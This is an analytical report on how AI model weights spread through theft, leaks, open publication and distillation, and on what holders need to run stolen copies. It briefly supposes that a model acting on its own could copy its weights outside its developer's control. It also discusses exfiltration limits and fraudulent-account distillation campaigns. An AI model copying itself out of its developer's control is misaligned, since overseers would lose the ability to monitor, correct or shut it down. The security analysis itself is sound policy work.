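| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
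| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets understate what states can do because an intelligence agency can reuse tools and access it has already paid for. RAND's experts mostly agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed much more about states. They also agreed that employees and other insiders are a serious risk.

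The scale helps forecast how many parties will hold a model because it shows who could steal it. A developer fully at level 3 should keep out criminals, leaving perhaps a handful of states as possible thieves. At level 1, any competent professional hacker could also steal the model.

The size of weights makes them harder to steal. An employee can remember a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) but not a terabyte of numbers. Most staff and customers also need only to use the model, not to read its weights, so a developer can keep the weights behind an interface that returns only answers. RAND's researchers therefore consider weights easier to protect than architectures or training data. In 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If only 10 megabits per second could leave unnoticed, a file the size of Kimi K3 would take two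 weeks to get out, which would give defenders time to react.

### How well the leading developers protect their weights

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not independently verify the report (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, Reuters via The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither had fully reached level 3.

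Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Outside assessors could miss defences that a company keeps secret. But Anthropic had conceded the main point in its own risk report in August, where it described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether Anthropic can keep out capable criminals.

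*Security*, an earlier talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a similar estimate. The speaker guessed that most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4, but stressed that no lab publishes this information.

Reaching the higher levels would be expensive and would slow research. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Mehta reports Rosen as saying that companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. A developer earns its revenue by connecting its model to millions of customers, so it cannot simply keep the weights offline. In 2026, researchers published a first version of a detailed standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Even this standard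 aims only for protection that could "plausibly thwart" the best-equipped states.

Leading AI labs are trying to improve their security by recruiting from American intelligence agencies, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Attackers' methods are also improving. The New York Times reported on 4 December that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to enter networks at several American government agencies, including sensitive ones at the CIA and FBI. Artex can automate attacks on many organisations in quick succession. RAND based its levels on the assumption that a large operation needs many skilled people, so tools like this could allow smaller groups to attempt what only states could manage in 2024.

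### The public record of theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights had become public by early December 2026 either.

Thieves have taken the weights of smaller models from at least one company. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells AI-written stories and AI-generated pictures. Its image models soon appeared on file-sharing networks, and hobbyists used them to make many other models. NovelAI had built the stolen models by further training Stable Diffusion, which was already public, so they were far from the frontier.

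The lack of confirmed thefts of frontier model weights is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. National security experts told RAND that most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. If each successful theft had only a one in ten chance of becoming public within a few years, there would still be a 73 per cent chance of no confirmed case after three thefts.

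The documented cases mostly involve know-how. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working with Chinese technology companies. According to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic mistakenly exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours. OpenAI accidentally let some customers select unreleased models from a menu for a short time, but they could only use the models and had no access to the weights.

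Know-how is easier to steal than weights but less useful on its own. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the methods that make AI systems better. The methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a thief can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. But a thief who learns a training method still has to train a model with it, much as Khariton still had to build the bomb.

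If a state stole a frontier model, it would probably keep the copy to itself, because publishing the weights would reveal the theft and give rivals the same advantage. A successful theft might therefore add only one holder, although a state able to steal the weights may well have the data centres to use them. A developer's own government could also obtain the weights without hacking, and RAND notes that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against companies at home.

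A model acting on its own could in principle also copy its weights to a computer outside its developer's control.

### Leaks from people who already had a copy

The two best-known language model leaks began with people who had received access from the developer or one of its customers. According to RAND, at least one of these cases, and arguably both, was an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

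In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but too many people already had copies for the requests to stop the spread. Programmers soon got the smaller versions running on ordinary laptops. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of the next generation, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

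The second leak was of a model from Mistral, a French developer. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and many people obtained copies. Users noticed that it answered much like Mistral's private models and performed nearly as well as GPT-4 on some tests. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed version of an old model, which Mistral had made by further training Meta's Llama 2.

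Both developers had given copies to outsiders, and each additional copy is another place the weights can leak from. If each holder has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among twenty holders is about 33 per cent. A developer can reduce this risk by letting customers use the model without sending them the file, which is how the leading closed models now work. Some copies still sit in other companies' data centres. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models to their cloud customers, who never receive the weights.

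These cases are too old and too few to show how often frontier models leak today. Two leaks occurred within about a year, and no comparable leak of a leading model has become public since. Two likely reasons are that developers stopped sharing weights they wanted to keep private and that anyone who wants a strong model can now download one legally.

### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Public release has spread weights much further than theft or leaks have. When a developer publishes its weights, anyone interested can get a copy the same day without having to overcome any security.

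The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from China. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth worldwide on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). It scored a little below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and both companies have since released stronger models. Z.ai, another Beijing developer, published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish large models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers credit open weights with helping China close the capability gap with the United States.

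American companies publish weights as well, but not those of their best models. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Both were much smaller than the models it was selling at the time. Google also publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model.

Licence terms vary. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the standard MIT licence (ElcomSoft, *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, 2026), which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, which imposes extra conditions on commercial users above a threshold. It had released the model's predecessor, Kimi K2, under a lightly modified MIT licence, so the new terms are less generous in at least this respect. Meta's licence for its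 Llama models requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

Licences affect companies that a court can reach, but they do little to stop a criminal group or hostile state from using a model it has already downloaded. They therefore matter a good deal when forecasting how many businesses will openly sell a model, but very little when forecasting how many parties will have a copy.

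People who download an open-weight model can run it, study it and train it further. But most releases leave out the data and code the developer used for training, so recipients don't get what they would need to train a comparable model from scratch.

### Whether developers are becoming more open

Chinese developers have published larger and stronger models each year, which suggests growing openness. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests and encouraged other Chinese companies to publish their own models. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as R1.

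Some companies that release open models have also kept model weights private. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued strongly for open models in 2024 but wrote a year later that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026 and kept the weights private. Alibaba has published dozens of models in its Qwen family, but in September 2025 it offered its largest, Qwen3-Max, only as an online service.

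Commercial incentives may explain much of this. A company that is behind can use free weights to attract users and developers and to reduce what its rivals can charge, while a company that takes the lead gives up more by publishing. If so, developers of open-weight models have a reason to close them as they catch up. But Moonshot published Kimi K3 when it was close to the frontier, so any incentive to close its models had not yet outweighed the benefits of publishing.

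Safety concerns may also lead developers to hold models back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers of open-weight models set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before release, because they cannot withdraw a model afterwards. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. Z.ai's support for this principle is significant because the company is known for publishing weights, although the framework is voluntary and leaves the decision about any particular model to its developer.

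Governments have done little to stop the publication of model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the rule exempted published weights. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. Websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which deters casual users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, determined users can still get the model from anyone who has stored a copy or posted it elsewhere.

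The supply of near-frontier open weights thus depends on a few companies, most of them in China. Those companies, or the Chinese government, could end new releases quickly. Existing copies would remain, but they would fall further behind the frontier each year. A forecast that assumes a steady flow of free models assumes that Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba will keep releasing them.

### How distillation works

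Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer first collects a large set of questions and has the teacher answer them. It then adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to produce the same answers. In mathematical terms, if the teacher answers question *x* with text *y*, training reduces

−log *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student gives to that answer. Repeating this over many examples moves the student's behaviour closer to the teacher's.

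Developers routinely distil their own models, mainly to make small, cheap versions of large ones. The controversy is over companies distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models.

In distillation, the student model never receives the teacher's weights. It starts with its own, which may be far more or far less numerous and arranged completely differently. Very different sets of weights can produce nearly the same answers, so no one can tell from the answers alone which set produced them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation as using captured outputs to train "a different model". Whether that model still descends from its teacher depends on how one defines descent.

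Model extraction, a separate technique, tries to work out the weights themselves from a model's answers. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer, a small part of the weights, from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder. Nobody has publicly shown how to recover a whole frontier model this way.

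### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Briefly's *Why AI Companies Are Suddenly Worried About Theft* repeats these figures. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity.

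The American government took up the accusation on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory naming six China-based companies. According to International Business Times UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026), the agencies described industrial-scale operations and suggested that the Chinese government may have known about them. Chinese officials had called earlier American accusations of this kind groundless.

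The evidence that companies queried these models is much stronger than the evidence about what they gained. Anthropic can see which accounts sent which questions, but it cannot observe another company's training runs. It also has a commercial interest in the accusation, which supports tighter limits on its Chinese competitors. Some of the questions may have served ordinary purposes, such as comparing Claude with a company's own model.

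The accused companies probably did not have Claude's weights when they ran these campaigns, because a company with the weights could have generated as many answers as it liked on its own chips, without opening thousands of false accounts. A government could still have stolen the weights and chosen not to share them.

Developers can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, blocking accounts that ask suspicious patterns of questions, and showing only a summary of a model's reasoning. Each measure also inconveniences honest customers. None can stop distillation completely, because a useful model has to give useful answers, and customers can save them.

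### How much capability distillation transfers

Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much training on answers from Claude or GPT improved their models. Measuring this would require training the same model with and without those answers and comparing the results. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on other models, and the results differ.

DeepSeek ran one of the clearest tests of distillation in 2025. It took an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained the same Alibaba model by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers, but that version solved only 47 per cent.

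A 2023 experiment by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley suggested the opposite. They trained several small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the models were about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had mostly learned its confident style and improved little at tasks the training examples did not cover. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from building a better base model than from imitating a stronger model.

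The two results are consistent if distillation mainly teaches a student model to use knowledge it already has. DeepSeek started with a stronger base model than the Berkeley team did, and trained it on complete chains of reasoning instead of short answers. On this view, distillation helps companies that can already train good models much more than companies that cannot.

The size of the campaigns also suggests that they supplemented the companies' own training. If an average exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 32 billion tokens. That is about a thousandth of the 30 trillion assumed above for Kimi K3's training, so the answers could not have replaced pre-training. They could still matter a lot in post-training, where developers use far less data. Sixteen million exchanges is twenty times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. At $15 per million tokens,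 the answers would have cost less than $500,000.

A distilled model can surpass the model it learned from if its developer trains it further in other ways. But a company that trains on a rival model's answers has to wait until the rival offers that model to customers. It also needs its own researchers, chips and training runs, none of which a holder of copied weights needs to start using them.

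## What a holder needs to run a copy and keep it current

Weights do nothing until chips run them, so a copy does not by itself give its holder a working capability, contrary to the objection's third premise. Nor does a copied model improve while other developers keep improving theirs. A holder who wants to use the model widely or stay near the frontier needs several things besides the weights.

### What the weights leave out

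Hardware is the most expensive thing a holder of the weights still needs. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the chips' fast memory. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes. An Nvidia server with eight B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of this memory, which leaves room for the temporary data that each conversation generates. Such a server costs around half a million dollars to buy, or perhaps $40 an hour to rent. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run.

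The holder also needs serving software, which splits the model across chips and groups users' requests. Grouping saves money because the chips spend much of their time reading weights from memory, and a single reading can serve many requests. For example, a server that handled one request at a time at 100 tokens a second would produce 360,000 tokens an hour, at $111 per million. If it handled 100 requests together at 20 tokens a second each, it would produce 7.2 million tokens an hour, at less than $6 per million. Free serving software is available for published models. Someone who stole a closed model would have to adapt it to that model, probably without the developer's code, and would need enough requests to keep the server full.

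The file also leaves out the training data and most of the developer's methods. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but little else. A thief might learn more if the developer had trained the model on internal documents, because the thief could then ask the model about them. One reader replied that current models have probably not seen such documents.

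A holder without the original data can still train the copy further on new examples, or connect it to a search engine so it can look up recent facts. Building a much better successor requires researchers who have run large training projects, and much of their knowledge is tacit, as it was for bomb designers.

### Two holders with the same weights

Suppose two organisations, A and B, hold the same model weights, for a model the size of Kimi K3. A has 100,000 chips and B has 5,000. Both use eight-chip servers like the one above. Each server runs 100 copies at once, where a copy means one conversation or one agent working on a task.

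| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Price of the servers | $6.25 billion | $310 million |
| Copies running at once | 1,250,000 | 62,500 |
| Time to produce 10 trillion tokens | about 5 days | about 3 months |
| Time for a training run that occupies all of A's chips for 4 months | 4 months | 80 months |

If both organisations use the model to search the same software for security flaws, A can finish searching and repair the flaws it finds months before B finishes its search, even though B's workforce is large by ordinary standards.

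Research pace is harder to compare because research depends on ideas and waiting time as well as computing power. In a simple model, the pace is proportional to *C*^*α*, where *C* is computing power and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 reflecting diminishing returns. A's research goes 20 times as fast as B's if *α* is 1, about 4.5 times as fast if *α* is 0.5, and about 2.5 times as fast if *α* is 0.3. Nobody has measured *α* well for AI research, so A's advantage is uncertain even when the number of chips is known exactly.

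Extra computing power can also make each copy more capable. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that rated models by how long a human would need to do the hacking tasks they could handle. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens, and about 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. A can use 20 times as many tokens on each problem as B, so it may solve problems that B cannot, even though their weights are identical.

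### Whether scarce chips restore the hardware comparison

Copying a model's weights does not add to the world's supply of chips, and a chip running one holder's copies cannot run another's at the same time. If power in AI depends mainly on chips, the number of organisations that matter depends on a capital-intensive industry, and estimates of that number based on hardware industries might still be about right.

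Trevor Levin, who worked on AI policy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote on the online forum LessWrong that developers must prevent the theft of any model able to speed up AI research dramatically. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that theft by a smaller actor was not that dangerous, because using the model for dangerous actions would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, which is hard to acquire in secret. He expected computing power to matter more than weights or algorithms, making the situation "more analogous to nukes", but said he was quite confused about how much dangerous inference would cost.

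Levin replied with an example. X, a company or country, has a model that can automate 90 per cent of AI research. X also has enough chips to train a much better model in four months and a roughly superintelligent one four months after that. Y steals the weights of the first model but has only a fifth of the chips, so each step takes it 20 months. X would reach the roughly superintelligent model in 8 months and Y in 40, so the theft hardly seems to matter.

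In Levin's example, neither side knows these figures. X thinks Y could need anywhere from 5 to 80 months, so it cannot rule out losing the race if it slows down. Without the theft, Y would first have needed 12 to 24 months to build a comparable model. X could then have counted on about 17 months instead of 5, and could have devoted more of its computing power to safety and more of its time to negotiating.

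This example is largely consistent with Habryka's claim about capability, since Y remains far behind, but it shows that a poorly equipped holder can still change how the leader behaves. Habryka agreed that theft would let more of the world's chips run the best model for AI research, and called that very scary.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, provides another reason to think that chips matter more than weights. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from the fact that developers can improve results either by pre-training a model with more computing power or by letting it use more when it answers. He suggests a rule of thumb for comparing the two:

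effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

Using 100 times as much inference improves a model about as much as using 25 times as much pre-training. The developer pays for pre-training once, and a thief gets the benefit free. But anyone who runs the model, including the thief, pays for inference on every task.

If a new model needed 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips could run only 1 per cent as many copies: 12,500 for A and 625 for B. Ord considers a future in which training stays at the level of GPT-4 and all further gains come from inference. Stealing weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, and he says that cost was falling about fourfold a year.

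Training compute has since grown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI used about 24 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 in 2025 as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, although it labels the Grok figure speculative. Ord also discusses the possibility that developers use extra inference during training, for instance to generate high-quality examples for the next model to learn from. The improvement would then be in the weights, so a thief could copy it. How much inference scaling reduces the value of a stolen model therefore depends on how developers divide their spending.

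*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from inference scaling. It argues that smaller models can match larger ones by using more inference, which narrows the gap between private and open-weight models. Ord's essay also allows for this, because someone with only a few important tasks could use many times the normal amount of inference on each. The two arguments are compatible, since heavy inference makes it harder to run a model for millions of users but easier to get one excellent answer from a mediocre model.

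A thief gains little commercially from stolen weights. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen OpenAI model, because OpenAI has more chips and lower costs per answer. If the model were unreleased, OpenAI could release it and undercut the thief. Another government might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth much when free models are only a few months behind. Selling access would also expose the theft, because a developer can train a model to give a peculiar response to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any suspicious service.

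Banerjee describes the post as hastily written. Its argument about prices applies mainly to thieves with few chips. A government that already controls large data centres but lacks a frontier model may be missing only the weights. Anyone with money and a plausible business can also rent chips by the thousand. Even so, copying creates new large-scale operators mainly among organisations that already have chips or can pay for them.

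### Uses that need only a few copies

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies how governments could lose the ability to halt AI development. *The Closing Window* considers an international agreement that would forbid the largest training runs and move all big clusters of chips into monitored data centres. Such an agreement might prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. But if someone had already trained one and its weights had escaped, Barnett thinks it could very likely run on a cluster too small to fall under the agreement's monitoring. Inspectors would then have to monitor small clusters too, which would be much more difficult.

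Barnett recognises a limit to this argument that fits with Ord's. A model that becomes dangerous only when it uses a lot of inference may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching.

Whether a few servers are enough depends on the purpose. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion objected to Habryka that someone seeking instructions for a biological weapon needs very little inference, and no longer needs the model after getting them. Habryka replied that he was concerned with human extinction, and that an AI capable of causing it would do so from the largest clusters years before a leaked copy could from a few chips. Even if he is right, his reply does not cover smaller disasters. But someone with a recipe for a weapon still faces the practical problems that slowed the bomb programmes.

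Hacking provides the best evidence about small-scale uses. A report from October 2026, summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, examined security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. At $40 an hour, $1,000 would rent an eight-chip server for about one day.

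Longer attacks are also cheap to attempt, though open-weight models do not reliably complete them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. No defenders responded to the simulated attack, so a real one would probably be harder.

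The third premise therefore holds only for some purposes. A criminal who wants a few working exploits gets most of the model's benefit with a copy of the weights and one rented server. A government that wants to monitor a whole population, or a company that wants to serve a hundred million customers, gets very little from the weights without a great many chips.

### How long a stolen copy keeps its advantage

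Even a holder with plenty of chips has a copy that ages. Suppose that the best open-weight model always matches the best closed model released *L* months earlier. If a thief copies a closed model on the day of its release, anyone can download an equally good one *L* months later. If the thief copies it *u* months before release, the advantage lasts

*S* = *L* + *u*.

A thief who steals a model *u* months before its release and needs *d* months to get it running can use it for only *L* + *u* − *d* months before an equally good model is free, where *L* is the lag in months between the stolen model's release and that free model's. With a lag of four months, a model stolen two months before release and running one month after the theft would give the thief five months of such use.

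A stolen copy gives the thief an advantage over people who use free models, but never over the developer, who still has the original and soon replaces it with a newer model. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had followed it with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by late April 2026, about one new version every two months.

Published estimates of *L* range from about four to seven months:

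| Estimate | Lag (*L*) | Advantage if stolen at release | Advantage if stolen 3 months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall capability, May 2026 | 4 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| The same data with a stricter test | 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| AISI, cyber, July 2026 | 4–7 months | 4–7 months | 7–10 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 months | 6–7 months | 9–10 months |

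GPT-5 illustrates how long a stolen model might stay ahead of open-weight ones. It scores 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released nearly six months after GPT-5, scores 148.2, a difference within the margin of error. Kimi K2.6, released more than eight months after GPT-5, scores 151.6. A thief who copied GPT-5 on its release day would have had a lead of roughly six to eight months over these free models.

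A copy also becomes expensive to run compared with newer models that perform as well. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. A year after stealing a frontier model, a thief could be running it on a half-million-dollar server while hobbyists got similar results from a gaming computer.

A thief who wants to stay ahead of free models has to keep stealing. If *L* is four months and each theft happens on a release day, staying ahead for three years takes nine thefts. If each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that all nine succeed is about 0.2 per cent. The attempts may not be independent. A spy inside a company might copy several models in turn, but developers are likely to tighten security after they discover a theft. Nuclear weapons do not need replacing every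 few months, so a count of nuclear states is much more stable than a count of parties holding near-frontier weights.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Part of the difference comes from the definition of catching up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with earlier closed ones. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark results to estimate each score's uncertainty, and counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with a closed model if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This generous test gives a lag of four months, while requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright gives six.

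The four-month estimate also depends on the choice of benchmark. Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, so developers can adjust their models until they do well on them, or accidentally include some in the training data. Private benchmarks keep their questions hidden from developers. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly because their developers focus more on raising public scores. If so, the estimate is too short for most real work.

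Private tests can err in the other direction and make the lag look too long. An evaluator who wants to keep the questions secret may run a Chinese developer's model through another company instead of sending the questions to the developer. If that company has set the model up badly, the model will score too low.

The estimated lag also depends on the length of the tasks. On 70 fairly short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In its simulated network attacks, which require a model to plan over many steps, the lag was nearly seven months. AISI regards the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the lag has shrunk.

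Other estimates are similar. The Lyptus Research study puts the lag in hacking at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* counts 204 days, or 6.8 months, between Claude Opus 4.5 and the first open-weight model it considers comparable for programming. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

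All of these estimates measure the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models can match, but a thief would want to know how long open-weight developers will take to match the model just stolen. AISI warns against assuming that these developers will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. After an unusually large jump, a stolen copy could keep its advantage for longer than the average lag suggests. Epoch AI notes that developers do not always release their best models, so an estimate based on released models understates the gap to the strongest ones.

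### A copy that can build its own successor

The estimates of shelf life assume that the holder cannot improve the copy. That assumption would fail for a model that could do AI research, because the holder could use it to develop a better model.

Suppose that free models improve by one month's worth of progress each month, and that the holder starts *L* months ahead. If the holder's own research adds *r* months' worth of progress each month, the lead after *t* months is *L* + *rt* − *t*. It reaches zero at

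*t* = *L* / (1 − *r*).

With no research, *r* is 0 and the copy keeps its advantage for *L* months. If *r* is 0.5, the advantage lasts twice as long, and if *r* is 1 or more, it never runs out.

Computing power still limits *r*. Suppose that A develops a model that raises its research pace from one month's worth of progress a month to three, and that B obtains a copy. B has a twentieth of A's chips, so with *α* at 0.5 its research is about 4.5 times slower than A's, which makes *r* about 0.67. If *L* is four months, B stays ahead of free models for about a year instead of four months, but A's lead over B grows by more than two months every month. The calculation favors B because it assumes that B's staff are as good as A's and that the developers of free models do not speed up.

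The best-known account of such a theft is in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In it, an American company, OpenBrain, develops a model that triples the pace of the company's research into better algorithms. OpenBrain decides not to release the model, Agent-2. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its leading developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind. Chinese intelligence believes it may get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, so it waits for a model worth the risk. In February 2027 it copies Agent-2's weights in fragments from about 25 servers in less than two hours.

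DeepCent then has to get the stolen model running efficiently. By the following month, OpenBrain has used thousands of copies of Agent-2 to make major advances and has built Agent-3. The theft speeds up Chinese research but does not remove OpenBrain's advantage in chips. Russian spies in the scenario also steal secrets from American AI companies, but these are not very useful to Russia, which has no notable project of its own. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Chinese government hackers also steal Agent-2, when DeepCent is more than six months behind.

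Both scenarios are fiction and provide no evidence about what a real theft would achieve, but they show what the exception requires. Banerjee similarly concludes that the most valuable model to steal would be an unreleased one that greatly speeds up AI research, such as a future model that makes its developer's research five times as fast.

Tests in 2026 suggest that models could not yet do this without substantial human help. Researchers gave AI agents 140 tasks, each of which was to improve one part of a machine-learning system, and the agents were far from reliably beating human-designed methods. They did better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones.

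*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study, found a similar division between engineering and research. It gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

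Developers report that their models are doing more of the routine work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained another model from fairly vague instructions. Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that humans made fewer than 10% of the decisions about research direction. It also said that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help.

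These results do not rule out a large speed-up short of full automation. Two unpublished papers are too few to show how well models do at open-ended research in general. A thief might also obtain a stronger model than any that outsiders have tested. A laboratory that already had researchers and chips could make them more productive by using a stolen copy to do much of its engineering. A holder with neither could ask the copy to design a successor, but would still need thousands of chips to train it.

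## When a copy counts as a separate lineage

The objection's fourth premise, that a new holder adds a lineage, is false if a lineage includes every model descended from one training run. But that definition may be too broad. If a government steals a model, retrains it for a year and uses it for its own purposes, the government and the original developer may no longer have the same AI in any sense that matters.

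### Three criteria for separateness

One possible criterion is descent, under which two models are separate if their weights do not come from a common training run. Another is control, under which two copies are separate if different parties decide what each one does, who may use it and when to switch it off. The third is behaviour, under which two models are separate if they respond differently in situations that matter, including untested ones.

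The right criterion for whether a copy counts as a separate lineage depends on the danger. It is descent if the danger is hidden flaws, and control of the copy if the danger is a reckless or hostile holder. Behaviour matters most when people rely on one system to catch another's mistakes.

Suppose a state steals a company's model and runs it unchanged. The copy has the same descent as the original and, apart from random variation, responds the same way to the same inputs. But control is completely separate, because the company cannot monitor, update or switch off the stolen copy. By contrast, when two businesses use the model through the company's own servers, the company can change or withdraw it for both, so neither business fully controls a separate copy.

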